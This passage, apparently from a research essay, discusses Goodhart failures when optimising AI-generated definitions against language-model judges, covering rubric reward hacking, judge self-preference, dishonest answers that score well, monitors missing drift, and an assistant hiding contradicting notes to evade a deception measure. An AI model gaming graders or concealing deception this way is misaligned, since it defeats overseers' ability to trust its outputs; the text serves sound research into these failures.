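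Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on medical and science questions. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

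Yang and colleagues point out that a stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, so strictness alone would not explain why one score fell as the other rose. The stronger judge's errors could have changed as the answers did. But in almost all of its errors, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the stronger judge did not, and the template-like answers also suggest a real decline.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak and a strong training judge. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria the training judge had newly credited and measured the share that all three checking models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The unearned credit went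 in roughly equal amounts to answers that met only part of a criterion, answers that left the required point unstated, and answers that made a different claim on the right topic.

The answers got worse even with the strong judge, because the rubrics were themselves biased. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. When the three checking models used the rubric, they chose the medical answers of the model trained with the strong judge over the untrained model's on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, the same three chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A rubric for definitions could easily have the same fault. If it gives points for mentioning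 intent, belief and harm, the generator will tend to mention all three, whether or not a log contains evidence of them.

Wang and colleagues could directly watch a bias grow because they had planted it. They gave answers a bonus for one feature at a time and recorded the step at which the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The benchmark scores in the table were measured after training. Without a planted bias, they were 33.3 for instruction following and 47.4 for medicine.

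| Planted preference | Onset, instruction following | Benchmark score | Onset, medicine | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Blessing phrases | None seen | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| A set format | Step 301 | 27.3 | None seen | – |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. In both fields, the model learned to satisfy a preference sooner if successful answers already tended to satisfy it early in training, which makes sense because training then rewarded the feature along with the success. These six cases tentatively suggest that a judge's most reasonable preferences may be the first to cause problems. Good definitions often draw distinctions, so a generator could quickly learn to include a judge's favourite distinction even where the definition doesn't need it.

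Since 2022, judges have changed from networks trained to predict preferences to general models that follow written criteria, but optimizing against them still makes true quality rise and then fall. The newer studies add evidence about the causes by separating a judge's mistakes from a rubric's omissions and testing known biases one at a time. They still rely on language models to estimate true quality.

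As a partial remedy, Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that meeting any one criterion was not always rewarded. With half left out, the largest model's scores from the stronger judge late in training were 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science, though the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs a rubric's defects before training starts. Neither approach removes a judge's taste if it affects how the judge applies every criterion.

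### Judges and model-written definitions

*NEON* (Tomaszewska, Czerski and colleagues, 2025), which describes a tool for tracking new Polish words, includes one of the few direct comparisons of judges and people on definitions. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 each defined 81 words after seeing five examples of their use. GPT-4o then compared each definition with a human-written one from the University of Warsaw's dictionary of new words. It preferred DeepSeek-R1's definition 49 times and the human one 23 times, with 9 ties. It preferred Llama 3.3's definition 46 times and the human one 30 times, with 5 ties.

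Three human annotators compared the same pairs without knowing who had written each definition, and all three chose the models' definitions less often than GPT-4o did. Their judgments of which definitions were correct matched GPT-4o's much more closely. The comparison also covered style, readability and conciseness, which probably explain why GPT-4o chose the models' definitions more often. The sample is small, and these definitions report how people use a word, so the result may not apply to definitions made for research.

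GPT-4o had written neither set of definitions. Judges can also favour their own work, which researchers call self-preference. A judge that rates its own answers highly may simply have written good ones, so Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, counted only unearned credit. For criteria that an answer had failed, they calculated

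(share the judge passes when it wrote the answer) / (share it passes when an unrelated model did).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and the ratios varied a lot by judge and task. On programming tasks, where tests determine whether an answer is right, most judges' ratios were significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 judged about 97% of the criteria there correctly, so its large ratio compares two low error rates. On simple instructions that a program can check, the average ratios were mostly just above 1, and only two judges' averages were significantly above 1. On medical answers, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick judged itself more harshly than others, with a ratio of 0.71. Self-preference shifted models' overall medical scores by up to 10 points.

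*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures self-preference another way, by comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of that answer. Every judge it tested on a set of medical questions ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even without being told who had written it. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, and removing the rubric did not weaken it. The judges seem to favour the kind of answer they would write, whether or not they recognize it as their own. An optimizing loop that uses one model as both generator and judge therefore has this bias before any training. The bias may partly explain why Opus accepted 60% of its own counterexamples in Drucker and Mahowald's sample, while human raters accepted 32%.

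### When the failure is adversarial

In the broad sense of adversarial Goodhart, the incentive alone is enough for a case to count, as with the cobra breeders. Gao and colleagues use a narrower sense, in which the model must actively manipulate the proxy, and they thought their models were too weak to do that.

A generator can drift towards a judge's taste without representing the judge, because training strengthens whatever scored well. This drift is closer to extremal or causal Goodhart than to a contest between two agents. If the generator works out who will rate its definition and words it to suit that judge, it is also adversarial in the narrow sense.

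A model's outputs can drift without its written reasoning showing it. Wang and colleagues found that monitors examining a model's written reasoning step by step missed three of the six cases in which a planted bias had taken hold, while an AI agent that compared early and late outputs found all six. Researchers who sample a generator's definitions before and after training to see whether their subjects have drifted can also check whether a phrase or distinction has become more common.

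*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a model can write for particular criteria. Its questions pressed for conclusions that the supplied evidence did not support, so an honest answer had to say that the evidence was insufficient. Language models wrote the rubrics, and another model's task was to score as highly as possible on them. On 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which model had written the rubric, it produced a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as an honest one. These rates are uncertain because they depend on the model setup that checked for dishonesty. When Qin and colleagues changed only that setup, the rate on one set of 45 answers rose from 33% to 76% with one alternative and 67% with another.

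In that study, the model had the rubric and instructions to aim for a high score. The result shows what a capable model can do when asked, but not how often a generator would do the same unprompted.

Researchers can test whether a generator has merely drifted toward its judge's tastes or is reasoning about the judge by telling it that a judge with different tastes will rate its next definitions. A generator that has merely drifted will probably keep writing for the old judge until further training changes it, while one that reasons about its judge may adapt at once. The researchers should keep the stated purpose of the definitions fixed, because a generator could also adapt to what it is told a new audience needs, which is often reasonable. Hiding the rubric and the judge's identity makes it harder for a generator to reason about the judge but does little about drift, which can result from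 the scores alone.

### Informed and idiosyncratic taste

A researcher might object that a loop should learn taste. Experienced scientists often sense that a definition is promising before they can say why, because they have spent years seeing which concepts proved fruitful. If so, a definition that pleases experts is more likely to be fruitful, and ignoring their taste would waste useful information.

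The objection is right about some preferences. Gangloff measured a standard for theorems that mathematicians largely share, which makes it hard to dismiss as personal whim. His language-model judge, however, did little better than chance on definitions. A preference is informed if it favors definitions that serve their purpose better, and idiosyncratic if it would stay the same regardless of how well they served it.

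The best evidence that an expert can pick out better definitions is a record of their earlier judgements. Suppose two experts each predict which definition in each of 40 pairs will sort answers better, before anyone runs the test sessions. One is right about 32 pairs, which would almost never happen by guessing, and the other is right about 21, which is about what guessing would give. The first expert's preference deserves weight even if that expert can't explain it. The second may have excellent reasons for liking certain definitions, but we have no reason to expect those definitions to sort answers better.

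Without such a record, researchers can ask what the preferred feature would let them do. An expert who likes the condition about the assistant's latest notes can point to cases it gets right, such as the missing file that the assistant later found. If an expert likes the commitment definition because it fits a respected theory of language, that reason concerns the theory and doesn't yet show what the definition would let researchers do. Agreement with colleagues is a weaker guide, because experts from one school may agree because they had the same teachers, and a dissenter who has read thousands of logs may be the only one to notice a real problem.

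Even an informed preference can stop being a sign of fruitfulness once a generator trains on it, just as technical vocabulary does once a generator adds it to every definition. The researchers would therefore need to retest the first expert's record on optimized definitions.

### The changed-judge test

The changed-judge test varies the judge and the wording separately. Researchers first ask other judges to rate the starting definition and the winning one for the same stated purpose. These judges should include models from other developers and people from other schools of thought, and none should have seen the original ratings. The researchers then reword both definitions without changing their content, check on a set of cases that each version still covers the same ones, and ask the original judge to rate the new versions.

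Here are invented results, with the last column taken from 200 answers in new test sessions.

| Definition | Original judge | Original judge, reworded | Other judges | Answers sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting definition | 68 | 67 | 66 | 88% |
| Commitment definition | 88 | 79 | 62 | 79% |

The commitment definition led by 20 points with the original judge. Rewording cut the lead to 12, so about 8 points came from style. The other judges did not like the content, which suggests that the remaining 12 points reflect the original judge's school of thought. The sorting results support the other judges. If the commitment definition had sorted 95% of the answers correctly, the original judge would have seen something the others missed, and the researchers should have kept the definition.

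The new judges also need some freedom from the original rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the same three models reversed their preference when they judged without the rubric, so changing only the judges would have left the rubric's bias in place. Researchers can tell the new judges what the definition is for and let them decide what matters.

### Why a panel can share the bias

Training on the average score of several judges reduces the influence of tastes that the judges don't share. If one judge in five gives a feature 5 extra points, the feature adds only 1 point to the average. But if all five do, it adds the full 5 points, so training on the average still steers the generator towards tastes the judges have in common. The judges will then agree about the winning definition, and their agreement will look like confirmation that it is fruitful, even if it only reflects a shared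 taste.

Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average error of *k* judges has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*k*.

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If ρ is 0.6, five judges leave 68% of a single judge's error variance, and an unlimited number leave 60%. Two judges with independent errors would leave 50%, so they would be better than any number of judges with ρ at 0.6.

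Language models may well have much in common, since developers train them on similar text and sometimes on each other's outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but that both made the various kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They also acknowledge that their three checking models could have shared some of these failings. Pombal and colleagues found that using a panel of models from five families reduced self-preference on simple instructions but did not remove it. The accuracy of the panel's members mattered more than the variety of families.

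Disagreement within a panel is still useful because it can help researchers find criteria that individual judges interpret to suit their own tastes. A taste that every judge shares produces no disagreement, so researchers need evidence other than judges' opinions to find it, such as the results of test sessions.

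## Scoring a definition by its later use

Researchers can keep a generated definition provisionally and judge it later by what it lets people do. Of the three scores that Gangloff tried on Mathlib's definitions, later use did best. A language-model judge that saw whole proofs roughly tied with his computed features except on curated lists of theorems, where it led. He attributes this lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. A new definition isn't in any canon yet, so there is reason to expect judges to do worse on it.

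### Counting uses, savings and solved problems

The simplest measure of later use is a count. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest tracking how much people later use the concepts an AI system discovers, as citation counts do for papers.

Researchers can also measure how much shorter a definition makes everything else. Barkeshli and colleagues describe a utility for a definition *A*, given a body of existing work *P*:

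utility = cost(*P*) − cost(*A*) − cost(*P* rewritten using *A*),

where the cost is roughly length. If a library has 10,000 lines, the definition takes 120 and the rewritten library takes 9,400, the utility is 480 lines. By one count, nested definitions keep the longest proof in Mathlib to about 600 lines, when it would take about 10¹⁰⁴ in basic terms.

A third approach is to fix a set of problems in advance and see whether a system solves more of them once it has the definition. Barkeshli and colleagues give the example of randomly chosen Diophantine equations, which ask for whole-number solutions. The system must find a solution to each equation or prove that none exists. Because the task stays the same, any improvement may be due to the concepts the system has added.

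The problems used to score a definition should include some that it wasn't made for, because a definition can also slow the search for a proof. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate the time to find a proof as roughly *b*^(α*m*), where *m* is the length of the shortest proof, *b* is the effective number of options at each step, and α is a factor of about 1. A good definition reduces *m*, but it also adds another option to try, which raises *b*. With α = 1 and *b* = 2, finding a 20-step proof takes about a million attempts. If a definition shortens the proof to 12 steps and raises *b* to 2.2, the search takes about 13,000 attempts. For another 20-step proof that the definition doesn't shorten, the search now takes about 7 million.

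### Recovering the Euler characteristic

In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program rewarded for proofs would find valuable concepts on its own. They chose the concepts that eventually resolved the trouble with polyhedra in Lakatos's dialogue. The quantity *V* − *E* + *F*, now called the Euler characteristic, is 2 for a sphere but 0 for a torus, the surface of a ring, because the torus has a hole. Explaining this properly required homology, an algebraic theory of holes.

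Homology assigns a surface three Betti numbers. For a closed surface, *b*₀ counts its separate pieces. If the surface is in one piece, *b*₂ is 1 if it has distinct inner and outer sides and 0 if it doesn't, as with the Klein bottle. For surfaces with two sides, *b*₁ is twice the number of holes. The central result is that

*V* − *E* + *F* = *b*₀ − *b*₁ + *b*₂,

which gives 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a sphere and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for a torus. The Betti numbers come from two matrices, one recording which vertices each edge joins and the other which edges surround each triangle.

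The program received the size, rank and nullity of each of these matrices for many triangulated surfaces, but not the formulas for the Euler characteristic or the Betti numbers. One agent searched for formulas that fitted the data and combined them into conjectures. A second agent, rewarded for thwarting the first, controlled which surfaces the first focused on. The first agent got its largest reward when an automated prover proved a conjecture, and a small one for longer conjectures. Using the target concepts was not rewarded unless it helped to produce long, provable conjectures.

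Aggarwal and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are the results for spheres and tori.

| Version | Statements with *V* − *E* + *F* | Statements with *b*₁ | Proved statements with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula search alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| Full system, noisy proof score | 1.2% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| No reward for proofs | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
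| No second agent | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |

The reward for proofs barely changed how often the Euler characteristic appeared, but it made *b*₁ nearly twice as common. This fits the history, since Euler found his formula by looking at examples, while homology developed from attempts to explain and prove it. Only the full system produced statements relating the two ways of calculating the Euler characteristic.

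The statements are weaker than the theorem. One is that if a connected, two-sided surface has *b*₁ = 0, then *V* − *E* + *F* is not 0, when it must be 2. Another includes a condition on *b*₂ that its conclusion doesn't need, perhaps because longer statements scored higher. A third assumes both that *b*₁ = 0 and that *b*₁ = 2. The prover accepted it because anything follows from a contradiction, so a count of proved statements would credit *b*₁ with a statement that applies to no surface.

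The experiment is good evidence that feedback from proofs can steer a program towards valuable concepts, but weaker evidence that a score could have identified those concepts afterwards. The concepts appeared in only a small share of the statements, and Aggarwal and colleagues recognized them because they knew what to look for. The data also made the program's task easier, because representing surfaces by these matrices was itself a breakthrough. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may not entirely control for this.

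### When the generator supplies the uses

*Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* (2011) describes a program, HR, that tries to form a new concept at each step. If it succeeds, it makes conjectures about the concept and evaluates the results. HR's productivity measure counts a concept's later uses in this process. The count is informative if the program selects its steps by other criteria, but a generator that is rewarded for productivity can raise any concept's score by using the concept more.

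Suppose the loop scores definitions of deception by the number of later lemmas that use them, and it arrives at this:

> An AI assistant's answer is deceptive to degree *n* if and only if exactly *n* of its claims do not appear in the assistant's notes.

The generator can now prove that an answer deceptive to degree 3 is not deceptive to degree 4, that deleting one claim lowers the degree by at most 1, and any number of similar lemmas. These lemmas are true, but they are about counting rather than deception. The definition gives the same degree to an assistant that hides two failed tests as to one that correctly recalls the year of a treaty without writing it down.

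This is causal Goodhart, because using a concept a lot doesn't make it fruitful, even though fruitful concepts do get used a lot. If training on the score teaches the generator to write lemmas just to raise it, the failure is also adversarial Goodhart. Dividing successful steps by attempts wouldn't help much, because the generator could attempt only steps that are sure to succeed.

Suppose researchers keep this counting definition for three months, along with the sound definition that looks at the assistant's latest notes or actions. During that time, teams that run the assistant set 20 problems without having seen either definition. One problem is to find out why false test reports became more common after an update. A research agent tries all 20 problems with each definition and with neither. The results below are invented.

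| | Neither definition | Counting definition | Sound definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own lemmas that use it | – | 40 | 0 |
| Outside problems solved | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Solutions that depend on it | – | 0 | 3 |

The counting definition leads by 40 to 3 in a plain count of uses. But the generator decided how many lemmas to write and could have written 400. The three solutions are better evidence because other people chose the problems, and the agent couldn't solve those three without the definition.

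The agent could still have solved the three problems by luck, so the researchers should run it again. If it solves them in 24 of 30 new attempts with the sound definition and in 2 of 30 without it, luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

The generator's own lemmas can have some value, and researchers can give them credit when they help to solve somebody else's problem.

Measures of compression have the same weakness. Suppose the generator adds 40 proofs to the library, each with a 30-line passage that the definition reduces to one line. The definition's utility rises by 40 × 29 = 1,160 lines, from 480 to 1,640, even if nobody wanted the proofs. A concept's age can also inflate its use, because a theory's first concepts have the most time to become connected to others. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that rewarding construction depth and connectivity often gave far too much weight to irrelevant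 initial concepts.

A score can also assign credit wrongly. The standard cautionary example is EURISKO, the successor to Douglas Lenat's early discovery program AM. EURISKO rated its heuristics, the rules it used to make discoveries. As people usually retell Lenat's story, one heuristic reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. This anecdote about one program illustrates the loophole but is weak evidence of how often programs find one, and *Discovery of Invariants through Automated Theory Formation* mentions later methodological criticism of Lenat's early work.

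### The outside-problem test

To measure use that the generator can't supply itself, researchers can:

1. have people who haven't seen the definition set the problems;
2. run the same system on them several times with the definition and several times without it;
3. have referees grade the solutions without knowing which runs had the definition.

A project called First Proof does something similar for proofs. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They themselves ran four AI systems on the problems. Thirty experts refereed the 39 resulting solutions without knowing which system had written each one. For seven problems, at least one solution was correct or needed only minor revisions.

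The project doesn't test definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues write that finding the right definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving conjectures, but that as of June 2026 they have no "concrete proposals" for experiments to measure whether AI systems can produce useful ones. Rerunning their benchmark with and without a new definition would not work well. The ten problems come from fields as far apart as computability theory and stochastic differential equations, so most definitions would be relevant to no more than two of them. A test of one definition would need many unpublished problems from a single field.

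Barkeshli and colleagues describe rewarding a system for creating abstractions as an open research problem. Their final test of a discovered concept is whether it helps solve an open problem, or whether it opens up many new directions and people go on to use it often. Their ten criteria for autonomous mathematical discovery include proposing new definitions and giving reasons for selecting discoveries. The last criterion is that the system should keep making discoveries in a closed loop, adding each one to its knowledge. In such a loop, the system itself makes later use of its discoveries, so the criterion that something independent should validate them becomes especially important.

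Applying these criteria can bring back the problems of judging. Barkeshli and colleagues had three language models rate five existing systems. Two of the models answered that Graffiti, the program that makes conjectures about graphs, does not propose new definitions, and one answered that it does.

A definition of deception is easier to test than a new mathematical concept because the researchers have stated a narrow purpose for it and can stage sessions where they know the right answers. The difficulty in First Proof arises when nobody knows beforehand what a definition will be useful for.

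### True names

Some researchers hope to find formulations of concepts that keep working under optimization. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth calls such a formulation the "true name" of a concept. He begins with a story about a Soviet nail factory. It made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and nails more like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight instead. Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure eventually fails in this way.

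His counterexample is a device that might leak secrets through stray radio signals. Its engineers could require zero correlation between the leaked signal *Y* and the internal data *X*, but a signal can carry information without being correlated with the data. Suppose *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and *Y* = *X*². The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows *X* exactly. The engineers could instead require zero mutual information, defined as

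*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. In the example it is about 0.92 bits. It is zero only if *X* and *Y* are independent, and then no eavesdropper can learn anything about *X* from *Y*, however clever they are.

Wentworth's test for a true name is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formulation also has the other properties people expect of the concept. He accepts that people sometimes succeed without one. Competition and reputation got people decent nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. The one-time pad, a cipher with a random key that is never reused, seemed secure before anyone proved it. But people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong, and couldn't easily tell which parts of a design mattered.

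A commenter on the post objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. If two fair coins, each flipped three times, both come up heads, heads, tails, the estimated mutual information is 0.92 bits even though the coins are independent. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems don't come from small errors. If a proxy is always within ε of the target, it can overrate the option it scores highest by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε, so the chosen option is at most 2ε worse than the best one. Serious failures require a proxy that is accurate in some places and far off in others.

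Any bound on a fruitfulness score's error has to hold for every definition the search can reach, and checking the score on ordinary definitions doesn't establish this. Even a proof about the mutual information between a device's secrets and its signals covers only the signals the engineers thought of, and the device may also leak secrets through its vibrations.

Another objection is that many concepts may not have true names. "Crab," for example, may have no exact formulation. An exact formulation may also miss what people care about. The Standard Model of particle physics describes the physics behind protein folding, but researchers still had to develop AlphaFold, an AI system, to predict how proteins fold. Defenders of true names reply that heat and motion also seemed messy before physicists understood them. Some concepts therefore have exact formulations and others may not, and it is still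 unclear whether deception has one.

### Robust targets and robust scores

Wentworth's claim is about a concept that people optimize for, such as zero mutual information. It doesn't guarantee that a score can be used to choose reliably between definitions, which the loop requires.

Suppose researchers use a reliable score and choose the sound definition of deception because it sorts an assistant's answers well. Developers then train the assistant to give fewer answers that the definition classifies as deceptive. The assistant could learn to omit from its notes anything that contradicts its answers. The measured rate of deception might then fall to zero while the assistant misled users as often as before. The score would still have been correct, because the researchers wanted a definition for sorting logs, but that definition isn't robust enough to be a training target.

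An unreliable score can also select a good definition. Suppose a loop had to choose between correlation and mutual information as measures of leakage. A judge that favors simple formulas might prefer correlation, while one that favors impressive-looking formulas might choose mutual information. The second loop would end up with a concept that withstands optimization, but its score would be no more trustworthy than the first loop's, and it could easily choose badly for the next concept.

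Researchers who want to use a definition of deception as a training target should say so before the search begins. They can then train a copy of the assistant against each promising definition and run staged sessions in which they know what the copy is hiding. If they detect less and less deception using the definition while the copy hides as much as ever, the definition has failed as a training target.

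### Delay, shared credit and old problems

The most obvious problem with scoring a definition by its later use is that the use can take too long to appear. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, Euler conjectured his formula in 1758 and Henri Poincaré proved the corrected version in 1895. That 137-year gap is too long for an optimizing loop. The loop could instead have AI agents do research with each definition, but someone other than the generator would need to choose the agents' problems. Otherwise, the loop would again be supplying its own uses.

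Testing by use also takes a lot of computation. Trying 1,000 definitions on 20 problems, ten times each, takes 200,000 runs. Researchers will therefore usually have to make a shortlist with a quicker score, and definitions left off it will never be tested by use. Adding a few randomly chosen definitions to the shortlist would at least show whether the quicker score is discarding good ones.

Credit is hard to divide when a solution uses several concepts. Suppose a solution needs both definition A and definition B. Removing either one loses the solution, so a test that removes one definition at a time gives each of them full credit, and the loop counts one success twice. If the solution needs only one of the two and either would do, the same test gives neither any credit, because removing one leaves the other in place.

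The Shapley value, a method from game theory, handles both cases. It averages a definition's contribution over every order in which researchers could add the definitions. Here it gives A and B half the credit each, whether the solution needs both or either one is enough. But the calculation requires a result for every combination of definitions, and ten definitions have 1,024 combinations.

Scoring definitions on fixed problems also favours concepts that suit the questions people already ask. In his tenth problem, posed in 1900, David Hilbert asked for an algorithm that would decide whether any given Diophantine equation has whole-number solutions. Mathematicians eventually proved that no such algorithm exists, and Aggarwal and colleagues credit the change of question with considerable progress in logic and number theory. A score that rewarded only progress towards the algorithm would have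 given no credit to the concepts behind that proof.

Problems can also be too close to published work. In First Proof's second batch, AI systems tended to do best on problems that resembled results in the literature. Three of the four systems solved one problem in discrete geometry by adapting its author's published proof of a similar result. On problems like that, a definition could score well just by making an old argument easier to adapt.

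Researchers can reduce this bias by letting outsiders add questions after seeing the definition. For example, an outside team might ask whether an assistant deceives other AI systems in the same circumstances where it deceives users. The definition's appeal may influence these questions, so the researchers should report them separately from the original problems. They should also wait to count a question until somebody with no stake in the definition has found it worth working on, because a generator can write questions as easily as lemmas.
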